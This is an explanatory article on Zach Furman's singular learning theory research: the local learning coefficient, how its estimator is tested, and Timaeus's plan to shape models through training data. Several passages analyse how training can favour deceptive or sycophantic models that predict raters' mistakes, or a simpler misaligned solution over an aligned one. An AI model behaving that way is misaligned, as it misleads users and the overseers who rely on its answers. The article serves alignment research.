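# Zach Furman's case that singular learning theory can serve AI alignment

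## Singular learning theory and the quantity Furman helped to measure

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of how models learn from data when many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for Bayesian statistics, using tools from algebraic geometry. Neural networks are models of this kind, and a small group of researchers now wants to use the theory for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. Zach Furman, one of these researchers, hopes SLT can show how training data shapes the mechanisms inside a network, and so how the network will act on inputs unlike those it trained on. Much of the work toward that goal depends on a single number, the local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ), and Furman's most direct contribution has been to test whether anyone can measure it.

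Furman worked in the aerospace industry before AI. When Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies SLT to alignment, launched in 2023, its launch post *Announcing Timaeus* listed him among its collaborators as an independent AI safety researcher. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) gives his affiliation as Timaeus. A more recent statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Zachary Furman* page, which cites papers from 2025, places him at the University of Melbourne. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, a larger alignment nonprofit, according to *Open Thread 445*. The publications on dblp's *Zach Furman* page start in 2023 with the "tuned lens", a method for reading off a language model's provisional predictions at each layer. Nearly all the later ones concern SLT: the LLC, a refined version of it for single components of a network, a "loss kernel" for interpretability,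 and Bayesian influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a model.

### Loss landscapes and dead neurons

A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For each setting w, the loss L(w) measures how badly the network fits the data. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss as a height over the space of all possible settings. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts at a random point and moves downhill in small steps to a single final point, estimating the slope at each step from a small batch of examples.

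Bayesian learning gives every parameter setting w a probability. It begins with a prior φ(w), and after n examples it produces a posterior proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. Watanabe's theorems concern the posterior, and how far they carry over to SGD is an open question.

Classical statistics assumes that different parameter settings always give different models, and that the loss near its minimum is shaped like the bottom of a bowl. Statisticians call models that meet these conditions regular. Neural networks are not regular, as a dead neuron shows. The common "ReLU" neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total is well below zero for every input in the data, the neuron is dead, meaning it always outputs zero. Its outgoing weights multiply zero, so they can take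 any value, and its incoming weights and constant can also change as long as the total stays negative. With ten incoming weights, ten outgoing weights and one constant, the parameters can shift in 21 directions without changing the network's output on the data.

Each such direction is a degeneracy, and a model that has them is singular. Most degeneracies are less exact than a dead neuron. Often the behaviour stays fixed only to first order, so the loss still rises as the parameters move, but it might rise as the fourth power of the distance instead of the square, as it would in a bowl.

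### What the coefficient measures

Degeneracy comes in degrees, and the LLC puts a number on it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, a paper whose final version appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2025, define it by volume. Take a minimum w* and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the settings in that ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume follows

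V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out and V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

Two loss landscapes, each with two parameters, illustrate this. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, and halving ε halves the area. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it vanishes along both axes, and the settings within ε of the minimum form a cross with thick arms. Along the arm where w₂ is near zero, the loss grows only as the fourth power of w₂, so the arm's width shrinks as ε^(1/4). That arm dominates the area, which gives λ = 1/4, and halving ε divides the area by only about 1.19. In a square from −1 to 1 on both axes, with ε = 0.0001, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the area and the cross covers 19%.

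λ is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a setting accurately enough to halve an already small error. That is one bit for the bowl and a quarter of a bit for the cross. Lau and colleagues therefore call λ a measure of complexity, where lower values mean simpler models. The usage has spread, and a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), explains the LLC in the same terms.

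In a regular model with d parameters, the good settings form an ellipsoid whose d axes each have a length proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2 at every minimum. Half the parameter count is then a fair measure of complexity, but it doesn't distinguish one minimum from another. In singular models, λ is at most d/2 and can be far lower. Lau and colleagues estimated an LLC of around 1,000 for a network of 1.9 million parameters trained on handwritten digits.

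λ also depends on the data, which matters a good deal for Furman's purposes. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ arises when someone fits the model y = w₁w₂²x to data whose true slope is zero. If the true slope is one instead, the perfect settings form a smooth curve, w₁ = 1/w₂², and the loss rises as the square of the distance from it. λ is then 1/2, double its previous value, even though the model and its parameters are the same.

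"Simple" here means simple for a given model to express. Lau and colleagues build a deliberately odd one-parameter model that blends the identity function with a random lookup table. Near the setting that gives the lookup table, the model depends on the eighth power of the parameter, so the table gets λ = 1/16 while the identity function gets λ = 1/2. This ranks the lookup table as simpler, the reverse of any ordinary standard. They suspect that real networks are less prone to this because their parameters act more like source code than like tuning knobs, but they present this as an intuition to follow up.

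A region's share of the posterior depends on its volume as well as on how well it fits the data. Near a minimum w*, the negative logarithm of the unnormalised posterior mass is approximately nLₙ(w*) + λ log n. Physicists call this quantity the free energy, and the posterior concentrates in regions where it is low. Suppose one basin has a loss lower by 0.001 per example, and a rival basin has a λ lower by 10. With 10,000 examples, the better fit reduces the free energy by 10 and the lower λ reduces it by about 92, so the simpler basin, with the lower λ, takes nearly all the probability. With a million examples, the reductions are 1,000 and 138, so the better-fitting basin dominates.

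The same number helps determine prediction error. For a Bayesian learner that averages its predictions over the whole posterior, Watanabe proved that the expected error on new data is the lowest achievable error, plus λ/n, plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. (Furman and Lau write the remainder as O(1/n), which would allow it to be as large as the λ/n term.) Here λ is the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among the best minima. At λ = 500 and 100,000 examples, the extra error is 0.005. A regular model with a million parameters would need a thousand times as much data to reach the same extra error. The formula applies only to new data from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover the different kinds of input that worry alignment researchers.

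### How the estimator works

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly in a space of a million dimensions. Researchers instead sample parameters near those of the trained network and record how much the loss increases. Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei proposed this method in 2023, building on an earlier estimator by Watanabe, and Furman joined Lau in testing it at scale.

The procedure starts from a trained parameter w* and defines a softened posterior around it, proportional to

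exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The term with γ is a spring that pulls the sampler back towards w*, so that it explores this basin and no other. The factor β, the inverse temperature, weakens the grip of the data, and the recipe sets it to 1/log n. A sampler called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) then draws points from this distribution. Each of its steps resembles a step of SGD: a push downhill computed from a small batch, plus the pull of the spring, plus a dose of random noise. After discarding the early steps, the researcher averages the loss over the remaining points and computes

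λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at w*).

The formula follows from the volume law. If V(ε) ∝ ε^λ, and each point gets a weight of exp(−nβ × its excess loss), then the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives λ. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an estimate of about 724. The special choice of β accounts for the researcher having the loss on a finite sample, not the true average loss. Watanabe showed that with this choice the estimate is right on average in the limit of large n. Furman and Lau's preprint mistakenly prints 1/β instead of β in front of the bracket. The AISTATS paper has the correct form.

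Watanabe's proof assumes a hard boundary around w*, and Lau and colleagues only conjecture that a suitable spring has the same effect. SGLD uses noisy gradients and is not guaranteed to sample the right distribution. In practice, the estimate depends heavily on tuning. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not spread out and the estimate is too low; if they are too large, the estimate is too high or the run diverges. If the sampler reaches a lower loss than it started with, the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC.

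### How accurate the estimates are

Without a proof, Furman and Lau relied on experiments. Their main test used deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with nothing in between. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is highly degenerate, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had recently derived a formula for its exact learning coefficient. Furman and Lau randomly generated several hundred of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and compared their estimates with the exact values. The estimates agreed closely with the formula across the whole range. They still agreed when the starting point was a minimum found by SGD, as it would be in real use.

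This is good evidence, but Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all the perfect settings, while the experiment measured the LLC at a randomly chosen one. Furman and Lau noted this and expected the values to be close. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) later built a stricter benchmark with exact LLC values at the points tested. All five samplers they tried could get the right answer on average at some step size. But plain SGLD consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate points, and many of its runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which rescales each parameter's step, did best.

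Furman and Lau also ran narrower tests. In one, they used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons to compare SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a standard sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation on the large ones. The noise from SGLD's small batches therefore had little effect on the estimates for this network. The test cannot show that either estimate is the true λ, because both are calculated with the same formula.

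Furman and Lau also checked for a fault that had discredited older measures of flatness. Dividing one layer's weights in a ReLU network by a constant and multiplying the next layer's by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, but it changes measures based on curvature. The true LLC provably stays the same. When they varied the constant over eight orders of magnitude, the estimated LLC held steady, but only after they had adjusted the sampler by hand, using the constant they had chosen. Someone with an ordinary trained network would have to learn that adjustment from the data.

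For networks that people actually use, there are no known exact values to check LLC estimates against. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, under different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on test images. They advise comparing estimates only between models that share a context. In 2024 Furman and Lau wrote that exact coefficients were not known for any deep nonlinear network, and that mathematicians would have to make substantial progress before anyone could tell whether the estimator is accurate for such networks.

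*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) has since given upper bounds on the local learning coefficient (LLC) for networks with one hidden layer. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated LLCs in several families of small models and recovered some of the scaling laws that theory predicts, while other results departed from them. The closest thing to a set of correct values for checking estimates comes from Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*. Their algorithm finds exact values for a broad class of two-parameter models, including deep networks whose neurons raise their input to a fixed power. They also ran SGLD on the same networks, using Timaeus's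 software. For neurons that square their input, with both parameters set to zero, the results were as follows.

| Depth | Exact λ | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 (0.750) | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 (0.250) | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 (0.107) | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 (0.050) | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 (0.024) | 0.006 | 75.2% |

Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used one fixed sampler setting throughout, although Lau and colleagues had warned that each kind of model needs its own. A network with two parameters is also very different from a language model, so it would be unfair to read this as a refutation. But the error is in the same direction as the one Hitchcock and Hoogland found for plain SGLD at highly degenerate points, and it tends to grow with depth.

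Researchers mostly watch whether the LLC rises or falls during training, so for many purposes the ranking matters more than the value. The estimates are more reliable for ranking than for value, and they fall with depth as the exact values do. But at depth two, SGLD ranked the network that cubes its input below the one that takes fourth powers, although the cubing network has the higher true λ (3/16 against 3/20).

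## Furman's argument: data shapes internal structure, and structure decides generalization

Furman came to this work because he worried about human extinction. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, he writes that AI looks increasingly likely to be one of the largest threats to human survival. He thinks the danger was easier to dismiss a decade ago, when superhuman AI seemed many decades away. He hopes the optimists are right. He regards his research as only one of many kinds of progress the problem needs, including social and political progress.

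Furman traces most of the technical failures he fears, such as models that deceive people, to a lack of understanding of how modern AI works. He grants that developers have had moderate success in training language models to behave well by carefully choosing training examples and reward signals. But they rely mostly on intuition to judge whether a model will be deceptive, how to change its training if so, and whether their safeguards would hold against a misaligned model. Furman, who spent years in aerospace, compares this to judging an aeroplane's safe cargo load by eye, which would be unacceptable in that field.

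Furman wants theory to do for AI what thermodynamics did for steam power. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on alignment, makes the same comparison and gives more of the history. Engineers built the early steam engines by tinkering. When they later pushed the engines to extreme pressures and temperatures, people died, the British and French governments investigated, and theory became necessary for safety. This history also gives some support to people who think trial and error will be enough for AI, since it worked for steam engines for a long time. The comparison favours Furman only if AI is about to reach the point where trial and error is no longer safe, which he believes it is.

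The February 2025 position paper lists eight authors, and Furman is not one of them, so its arguments are his colleagues'. But Hoogland (2025), in *SLT for AI Safety*, describes a position paper by the same eight people plus Furman and Stan van Wingerden, so Furman seems to have joined a later version.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

The March 2023 forum post *Are extrapolation-based AIs alignable?* asked whether any training dataset could make a model's extrapolations lead to good outcomes, even in the hands of bad people. Furman replied that this was too hard a place to start. He said society might deal with bad users through coordination, but nobody knew whether such a dataset existed even if everyone meant well. The post's author then asked what a million well-meaning volunteers should put in the dataset, and Furman said he didn't know.

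The problem, as Furman saw it, is that models with similarly low training loss can behave in many different ways on inputs unlike the training data. For example, if an assistant is trained only on conversations in which the helpful answer is also the one that pleases the user, "help the user" and "please the user" fit those conversations equally well. The two rules call for different answers only in a new kind of conversation. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard tests can't provide assurance for general systems in wide use, because two models can pass the same tests by different means.

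The outcome then depends on which solution training tends to produce. Furman pointed to some evidence that networks tend to learn simple strategies. If they do, developers could try to build a dataset for which the simplest good way to predict the labels is to imitate an aligned human. He called this "incredibly handwave-y" and explained how it could fail. Training will favour a more complex solution over a simpler one if it fits the labels better. Suppose the human raters unknowingly mark some false answers as true. A model that predicts what the raters believe will then match the labels better than one that tells the truth. Furman thought the sycophancy of chatbots at the time already showed this happening, but he didn't consider the approach completely doomed.

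### Mechanisms that mirror the data

Furman cites an experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained one image classifier on correctly labeled photographs and another with the same architecture on the same photographs with random labels. Both fitted their training sets almost perfectly, but only the one trained on correct labels did well on new photographs of the same kind. The architecture and training method were identical, so the data must have made the difference.

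Furman goes further and claims that the mechanisms that form inside a network resemble the process that produced its data. His main example in 2023 was a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict the next legal move. Researchers nevertheless found a record of the board inside it. They could read each square almost perfectly with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's activations, once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When they altered the record, the network's predictions changed to match, which showed that the network was using it.

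In August 2023 Furman called this kind of match the most striking finding from interpretability, and said he would distrust any general theory of deep learning that couldn't explain it. He and another commenter discussed the neural tangent kernel, a theory of very wide networks in which neurons barely change during training. That theory makes the Othello result surprising, because a random network would almost never contain board detectors.

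The result is better evidence about what networks represent than about how they compute it. Furman conceded that the network might compute the board with something like a large lookup table. Researchers who later analyzed an eight-layer version found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that the network also had a single neat algorithm, but their best guess was that it used only the rules.

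Furman preferred SLT because it did more than any other theory he had found to make deep learning "less surprising". Classical statistics predicts that a model with far more parameters than it needs will fit the noise in its data. In SLT the effective number of parameters depends on the data, as λ does for the toy model y = w₁w₂²x, so a huge network can act like a small one when the pattern in the data is simple. Another commenter objected that most theories of deep learning can explain the success of oversized networks. Furman agreed that this point alone counted for little, but added that SLT also gives quantitative explanations of some sudden changes in small networks during training. He most wanted a theory to explain the link between a network's structure and the structure of the world, and SLT's account of that link was still undeveloped. He saw a hint of one in the fact that statistical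 models with a hierarchical structure are singular, and their singularities reflect the hierarchy.

#### A network that learned to add

By January 2026 Furman had a cleaner example in modular addition, which works like a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 12,769 possible sums. Researchers trained a small network on about 30% of them, and it soon got all of those right while doing no better than chance on the rest. They kept training, and its accuracy on the unseen sums jumped to nearly 100% over a few thousand steps, a phenomenon called grokking.

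Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the method the network had found. It places each number at an angle on a circle, and does this at several frequencies k. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs using the standard identities for adding angles. Finally, it scores each possible answer c with terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Every term equals 1 at the right answer, which for 100 + 50 is 37. A single frequency is not enough to pick out 37, because the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 at k = 1. That answer scores −0.94 at k = 50, so adding up several frequencies makes 37 stand out clearly.

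Furman stresses that the network had already fitted its training sums almost perfectly before it learned this method, so a better fit can't explain why the method replaced memorization. He says the cause in this case was weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that the researchers had added to training. The experiment is good evidence that two mechanisms can fit the same data and generalize differently, but weak evidence that degeneracy determines which one a network learns. The unseen sums also came from the same table as the training sums, whereas Furman's safety concern is about inputs of a new kind.

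Larger networks can contain similar structure. Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on more than a million photographs. Its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which are built from detectors for simpler shapes and edges. The network also uses these edge detectors to detect faces and buildings.

Furman also gives a general reason to expect such structure. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of d inputs to within an error ε, a model needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the function is. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten inputs already require around ten billion parameters, and a one-megapixel image would require more parameters than there are atoms in the universe. Real networks work with far fewer, so the tasks they learn can't be arbitrary functions. Furman proposes that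 real tasks break down into simple steps, as computer programs do, and that networks learn these steps. For any efficient circuit of logic gates, some neural network of manageable size does the same job, so networks can represent such solutions, but this doesn't show that training would find them.

### From parameters to effective program to function

From these cases, Furman hypothesizes that deep learning works because it in effect searches for simple programs that explain the data. He uses "program" to mean a solution built from simple pieces, each of which handles only a few inputs. He doesn't claim credit for the hypothesis, which he says is common among researchers at the leading labs. The theoretical ideal of such a search is Solomonoff induction, a scheme from the 1960s that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones a higher prior probability. No computer can run it,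 so Furman has to explain how SGD could do anything similar when the loss doesn't include program length.

His explanation adds a layer between a network's parameters and its behaviour:

parameters → effective program → function.

Furman compares a network to an FPGA, a chip with a fixed grid of components that an engineer can configure into different circuits. Every configuration takes the same number of bits, but some circuits are much simpler than others. Similarly, every setting of a network has the same number of parameters, but a network full of dead neurons works like a smaller one. Degeneracy lets a single parameter space contain mechanisms of many sizes.

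It could also tilt training towards the smaller ones. For a Bayesian learner the reason is volume, which λ measures. For SGD, Furman has a different reason in mind. The loss depends on the parameters only through the function f_w that the network computes, so L(w) = ℓ(f_w). By the chain rule, the slope of the loss in a direction v is

∇ᵥL = ℓ′(f_w)·∇ᵥf_w.

In a degenerate direction, ∇ᵥf_w is zero, so the loss has zero slope for any data. Near a degenerate setting, the slope is close to zero, so SGD has trouble moving away from it.

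The toy model y = w₁w₂²x shows both the effect and a problem with it. At w₂ = 0, small changes to either parameter have no first-order effect on the output, so SGD started there stays at a simple but wrong solution, even if the correct slope is one. Furman's mechanism explains why training might linger at simple solutions, but not, by itself, why training should end at one that is also good. He has also warned against concluding that networks favour simple functions just because SLT favours low λ, since the argument can easily become circular. Lau and colleagues' odd model illustrates the danger, because in it λ is lower for a random lookup table than for the identity function.

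One reader questioned whether the argument needs internal structure as a step between data and generalization. The reader pointed out that a trained network is already a program, and that every network of a given design has the same length. The reader also argued that generalization depends only on the function, so a lookup table and a trigonometric method that give the same outputs everywhere generalize identically. On this view, Furman should talk about simple functions instead of programs.

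Furman replied that a simple function can't be defined without mentioning programs, since a function counts as simple when some short program computes it. SGD works only with the network's current program and nearby parameter settings, not with every program that computes the same function, so two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. In the toy model, the settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (4, ½) both give y = x. If the data change to y = 2x, one small step of gradient descent moves the second model's slope about 3.2 times as far as the first's.

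The reply shows that mechanisms matter while a network is still learning, which includes fine-tuning and most alignment training. Once training stops, the reader is right that the function alone determines every output. The mechanism is still useful to a safety researcher as evidence, because nobody can check a function on every input, and knowing how a network computes its answers may help predict its outputs on untested inputs.

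Furman agreed with the reader that a bias towards simplicity explains good performance only if real-world tasks also tend to have simple solutions. He accepted that this fact about the world still needs explaining.

### When the simpler solution is the misaligned one

So far simplicity has mostly appeared as a virtue, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe how it could work against alignment. They compare a simple but misaligned solution U with a complex but aligned solution V. Subtracting the free energy of U, n·loss + λ·log n, from that of V gives the log-odds of U over V:

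log(p(U)/p(V)) ≈ (λ_V − λ_U)·log n − n·(loss_U − loss_V).

The misaligned solution is favored while n/log n is less than the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. For example, if its loss is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 40, it is favored while n/log n is below 4,000.

| Training examples | Penalty for worse fit | Saving from lower λ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 368 | Misaligned |
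| 43,000 | 430 | 427 | About even |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 461 | Aligned |

The aligned solution wins with enough data, but that can take a very large number of examples. The gap in loss is an average over all the training examples, so failures in rare situations hardly affect it. If the misaligned solution goes wrong on one example in 10,000, and each error adds 1 to the loss on that example, the gap is 0.0001, and the aligned solution doesn't pull ahead until about 6.3 million examples. If the two solutions behave identically on all the training data, the gap is zero and the simpler one stays ahead however much data there is.

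Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cast the misaligned solution as the simple one because human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule of thumb that satisfies most of those values takes fewer effective parameters. In their example, developers write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together single out one best way to behave, but training could still settle on a shortcut. Compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make this worse, because compression usually gives up some accuracy for simplicity. This is plausible, but they don't measure λ for an aligned or a misaligned solution.

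The calculation also concerns the Bayesian posterior, so to apply it to real training, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suppose that SGD behaves over time like a posterior that is seeing more and more data. Their evidence comes from Liam Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. As the theory predicts, the networks first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that had memorized the training problems. But this means that as training went on, the networks abandoned the simple solution, which was the one that generalized.

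Furman's 2023 worry about flawed labels involves the same tradeoff between loss and λ. Suppose the raters' mistakes raise a truthful model's loss by 0.01, and learning to predict those mistakes raises λ by 40. The numbers in the table still apply, but the truthful model is now the simple one. It has the advantage until about 43,000 examples, after which the advantage passes to the model that matches the raters' beliefs. More data from the same raters would only increase that model's advantage.

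## How Timaeus hopes to turn the theory into alignment tools

If more data can strengthen a misaligned solution, developers need to know which data to add, and Timaeus wants to use SLT to work that out. Under its plan, researchers measure the structure inside a network, watch it form during training, trace it to the training examples behind it, and choose data that will produce the structure they want. Furman's papers on the LLC, its refined version and influence functions cover the first three steps but not the fourth.

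### From sudden changes to the choice of data

Timaeus began with a narrower agenda. In 2023 it focused on developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by watching it form during training. The agenda centred on phase transitions, which in physics are abrupt changes such as water freezing. In SLT, the posterior can jump from one region of parameter space to another as data accumulates. The researchers conjectured that most sudden changes during training are jumps of this kind, and that enough of a network's structure forms in them to make them worth studying above all else.

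Sudden changes inside a model matter for safety because they can make earlier tests a poor guide to its current behaviour. When a model changes gradually, testers can see where its behaviour is heading and step in. If a shift in λ revealed a sudden change as it happened, developers could stop the training run, or at least know when to test again and which part of the network to inspect. The most ambitious hope was to prevent a trait such as deceptiveness from forming at all.

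In early 2024, Timaeus reported that two small transformers, a language model with 3 million parameters and a regression model with 50,000, did learn in distinct stages. But the stages did not necessarily happen within a few training steps, so the researchers began to call them "developmental stages" instead. This weakens the argument from surprise, since developers have time to notice a slow change. However, the LLC also revealed some stages that didn't show up in the loss, and a developer who watches only the loss would miss those even if they were slow.

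By 2025 the emphasis had moved from detecting changes to causing them. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Timaeus's executive director, Hoogland (2025), described alignment as choosing the right data and added, "That's it." He reasoned that developers align models with the same methods they use to make them capable. Reinforcement learning produces a better reasoner from maths problems with checkable answers and a more agreeable assistant from people's preferences, and the main difference is the data.

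An audience member asked why data matters more than the other ingredients. Hoogland replied that training one architecture on different datasets gives completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. This is a reasonable case for starting with data, but it doesn't show that data determines everything about a model.

Timaeus describes a correspondence between four kinds of structure that links data to behaviour. Patterns in the data shape the loss landscape, the landscape guides the path of training, and that path determines which mechanisms the network ends up with. On this view, watching a network develop is a way to learn how the data affects it. If researchers could also work backwards from mechanisms to data, even partly, they could start with a mechanism they want and find data that leads to it.

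### Attention heads that grow apart

The most detailed example is *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024), a paper Furman co-wrote that follows the attention heads of the 3-million-parameter language model through training. An attention head carries information forward from some of the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). This model is easy to study because it has two layers of heads and little else.

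The ordinary LLC gives one number for a whole network. Wang and colleagues refined it in two ways. They can hold every weight fixed except those in one head, so that λ measures the complexity of that head alone. They can also compute the loss on different data, such as computer code, so that λ measures how much the network or head has learned about code. For a chosen set of weights V and a data source q′, the refined coefficient is

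λ(w*; V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0,

where vol(t) is the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within t of the trained model's. To estimate this λ, the researchers run the usual sampler but let it move only the weights in V, and they compute the loss on q′.

The heads' λ curves looked alike early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, given only these curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched what the heads do. Some heads attend to the previous token and some to the current one. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it. The remaining heads mostly memorize "multigrams", common sequences of three or four tokens that may have gaps in them. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more multigrams ended with a higher λ than heads that follow a simple rule.

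A measure of complexity should behave this way, so the result supports the refined LLC as a measuring tool. It is weaker evidence that sorting the heads requires the LLC. Hoogland told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* that a bunch of other techniques could probably sort them too.

Wang and colleagues ran a sharper test by switching the data to code, where they had predictions to check. They expected induction to matter more, because variable names and syntax repeat in code, and heads that memorize phrases uncommon in code to matter less. The estimates rose and fell as predicted. Two induction heads had nearly identical λ on ordinary data, but one scored much higher on code. Disabling that head did the most damage to predictions involving punctuation and special characters. This pattern was weaker in the examples most affected by disabling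 the other head.

#### Finding a circuit

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed mechanism. A single head can predict simple multigrams, but more complicated ones, such as nested brackets, may need heads in both layers to work together. The researchers suspected that as heads began to coordinate, they would lose some of what they had memorized earlier. To test this, they trained a one-layer model, which can learn only the simple multigrams, and used its output as the data source q′. The refined LLC then tracked how much information about simple multigrams each head retained.

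About halfway through the model's five stages, this λ began to fall relative to λ on the full data. Most of the heads with the largest drops had taken on other functions, which explained the fall. But the first-layer multigram heads also had some of the largest drops, even though disabling them still damaged multigram prediction. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads were losing their own simple multigrams and passing information to the second layer instead.

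The researchers checked the guess with established tools. Late in training, disabling one first-layer head hurt performance on the same bracket patterns as disabling a bracket-matching head in the second layer. At step 8,500, that first-layer head had been handling different sequences. The researchers then replaced the output of the first-layer multigram heads with its average, but only where it fed into the bracket-matching head. By the end of training, this raised the loss on nested brackets and made little difference to unnested ones. They also measured how much each second-layer head reads from the part of the network's internal state that a given first-layer head writes to. For pairs of multigram heads, these scores rose together in the fourth stage.

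So the LLC helped the researchers decide where to look, while most of the evidence came from older methods. That help is still useful in a large model with too many heads to examine one by one. But it took all this work to find one circuit in a tiny network, and Hoogland told Filan that the team still didn't fully understand the model.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

Refined LLCs can suggest that code shaped a certain head, but not which pieces of code. For that, researchers use influence functions, which estimate how a model's loss on some query q would change if one training example i counted slightly more. The classical formula is

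influence = −∇ℓ_q · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ,

where ∇ℓ_q and ∇ℓᵢ are the slopes of the two losses and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of curvatures of the training loss. The formula in effect divides by curvature. In a neural network many directions are degenerate and have no curvature, so H has no inverse.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid H altogether. Furman contributed to the theory, while Hoogland conceived the project and derived the method's local form. Instead of a single trained setting, they use a cloud of nearby settings, which they draw with the same spring-tethered sampler that estimates the LLC. Each setting in the cloud has a probability proportional to exp(−Σβᵢℓᵢ), apart from the spring, where βᵢ is the weight on example i and normally equals 1. Differentiating the average of ℓ_q with respect to βᵢ gives

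BIF = −(E[ℓᵢℓ_q] − E[ℓᵢ]·E[ℓ_q]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓ_q).

If the losses on two examples rise and fall together as the parameters vary, training more on one will lower the loss on the other.

The two methods agree for an ordinary bowl. With one parameter, a curvature of 4, and losses with slopes of 2 and 6, the classical formula gives −6 × ¼ × 2 = −3. Without the spring, the cloud has a variance of ¼, so the covariance is 2 × 6 × ¼ = 3 and the BIF is also −3. At zero curvature the classical formula fails, while the spring keeps the covariance finite. Practitioners already handled this by adding a small constant to the curvature, which amounts to adding the same spring. Unlike that fix, the new method is sensitive to the finer shape of the landscape and doesn't require a matrix too large to compute for big models.

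The best test of an influence method is to change the training data, retrain, and check whether the method's predictions were right. Kreer and colleagues did this with ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, retraining it on many random subsets of its data. Their method did about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the classical formula. It was slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on large ones. Both clearly beat two simpler methods. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network.

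Language models are a harder case. On Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters, the new method predicted the effects of fine-tuning on different data less well than EK-FAC did, and Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling. On Pythia-2.8B, which is 200 times larger, they found sensible links between individual tokens, such as "She" and the French "elle", or "3" and "three". In a speed test on models from the same family, using 400 training sequences and 18 queries, their method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so nobody knows how accurate the method's results were.

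#### A map of what the network treats as similar

The same covariance can show how a network organizes its data. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) compute it for every pair of inputs and treat a high value as a sign that the network handles the two similarly. Furman led the theory and the definition of the kernel, so he contributed more to this tool than to any of Timaeus's others.

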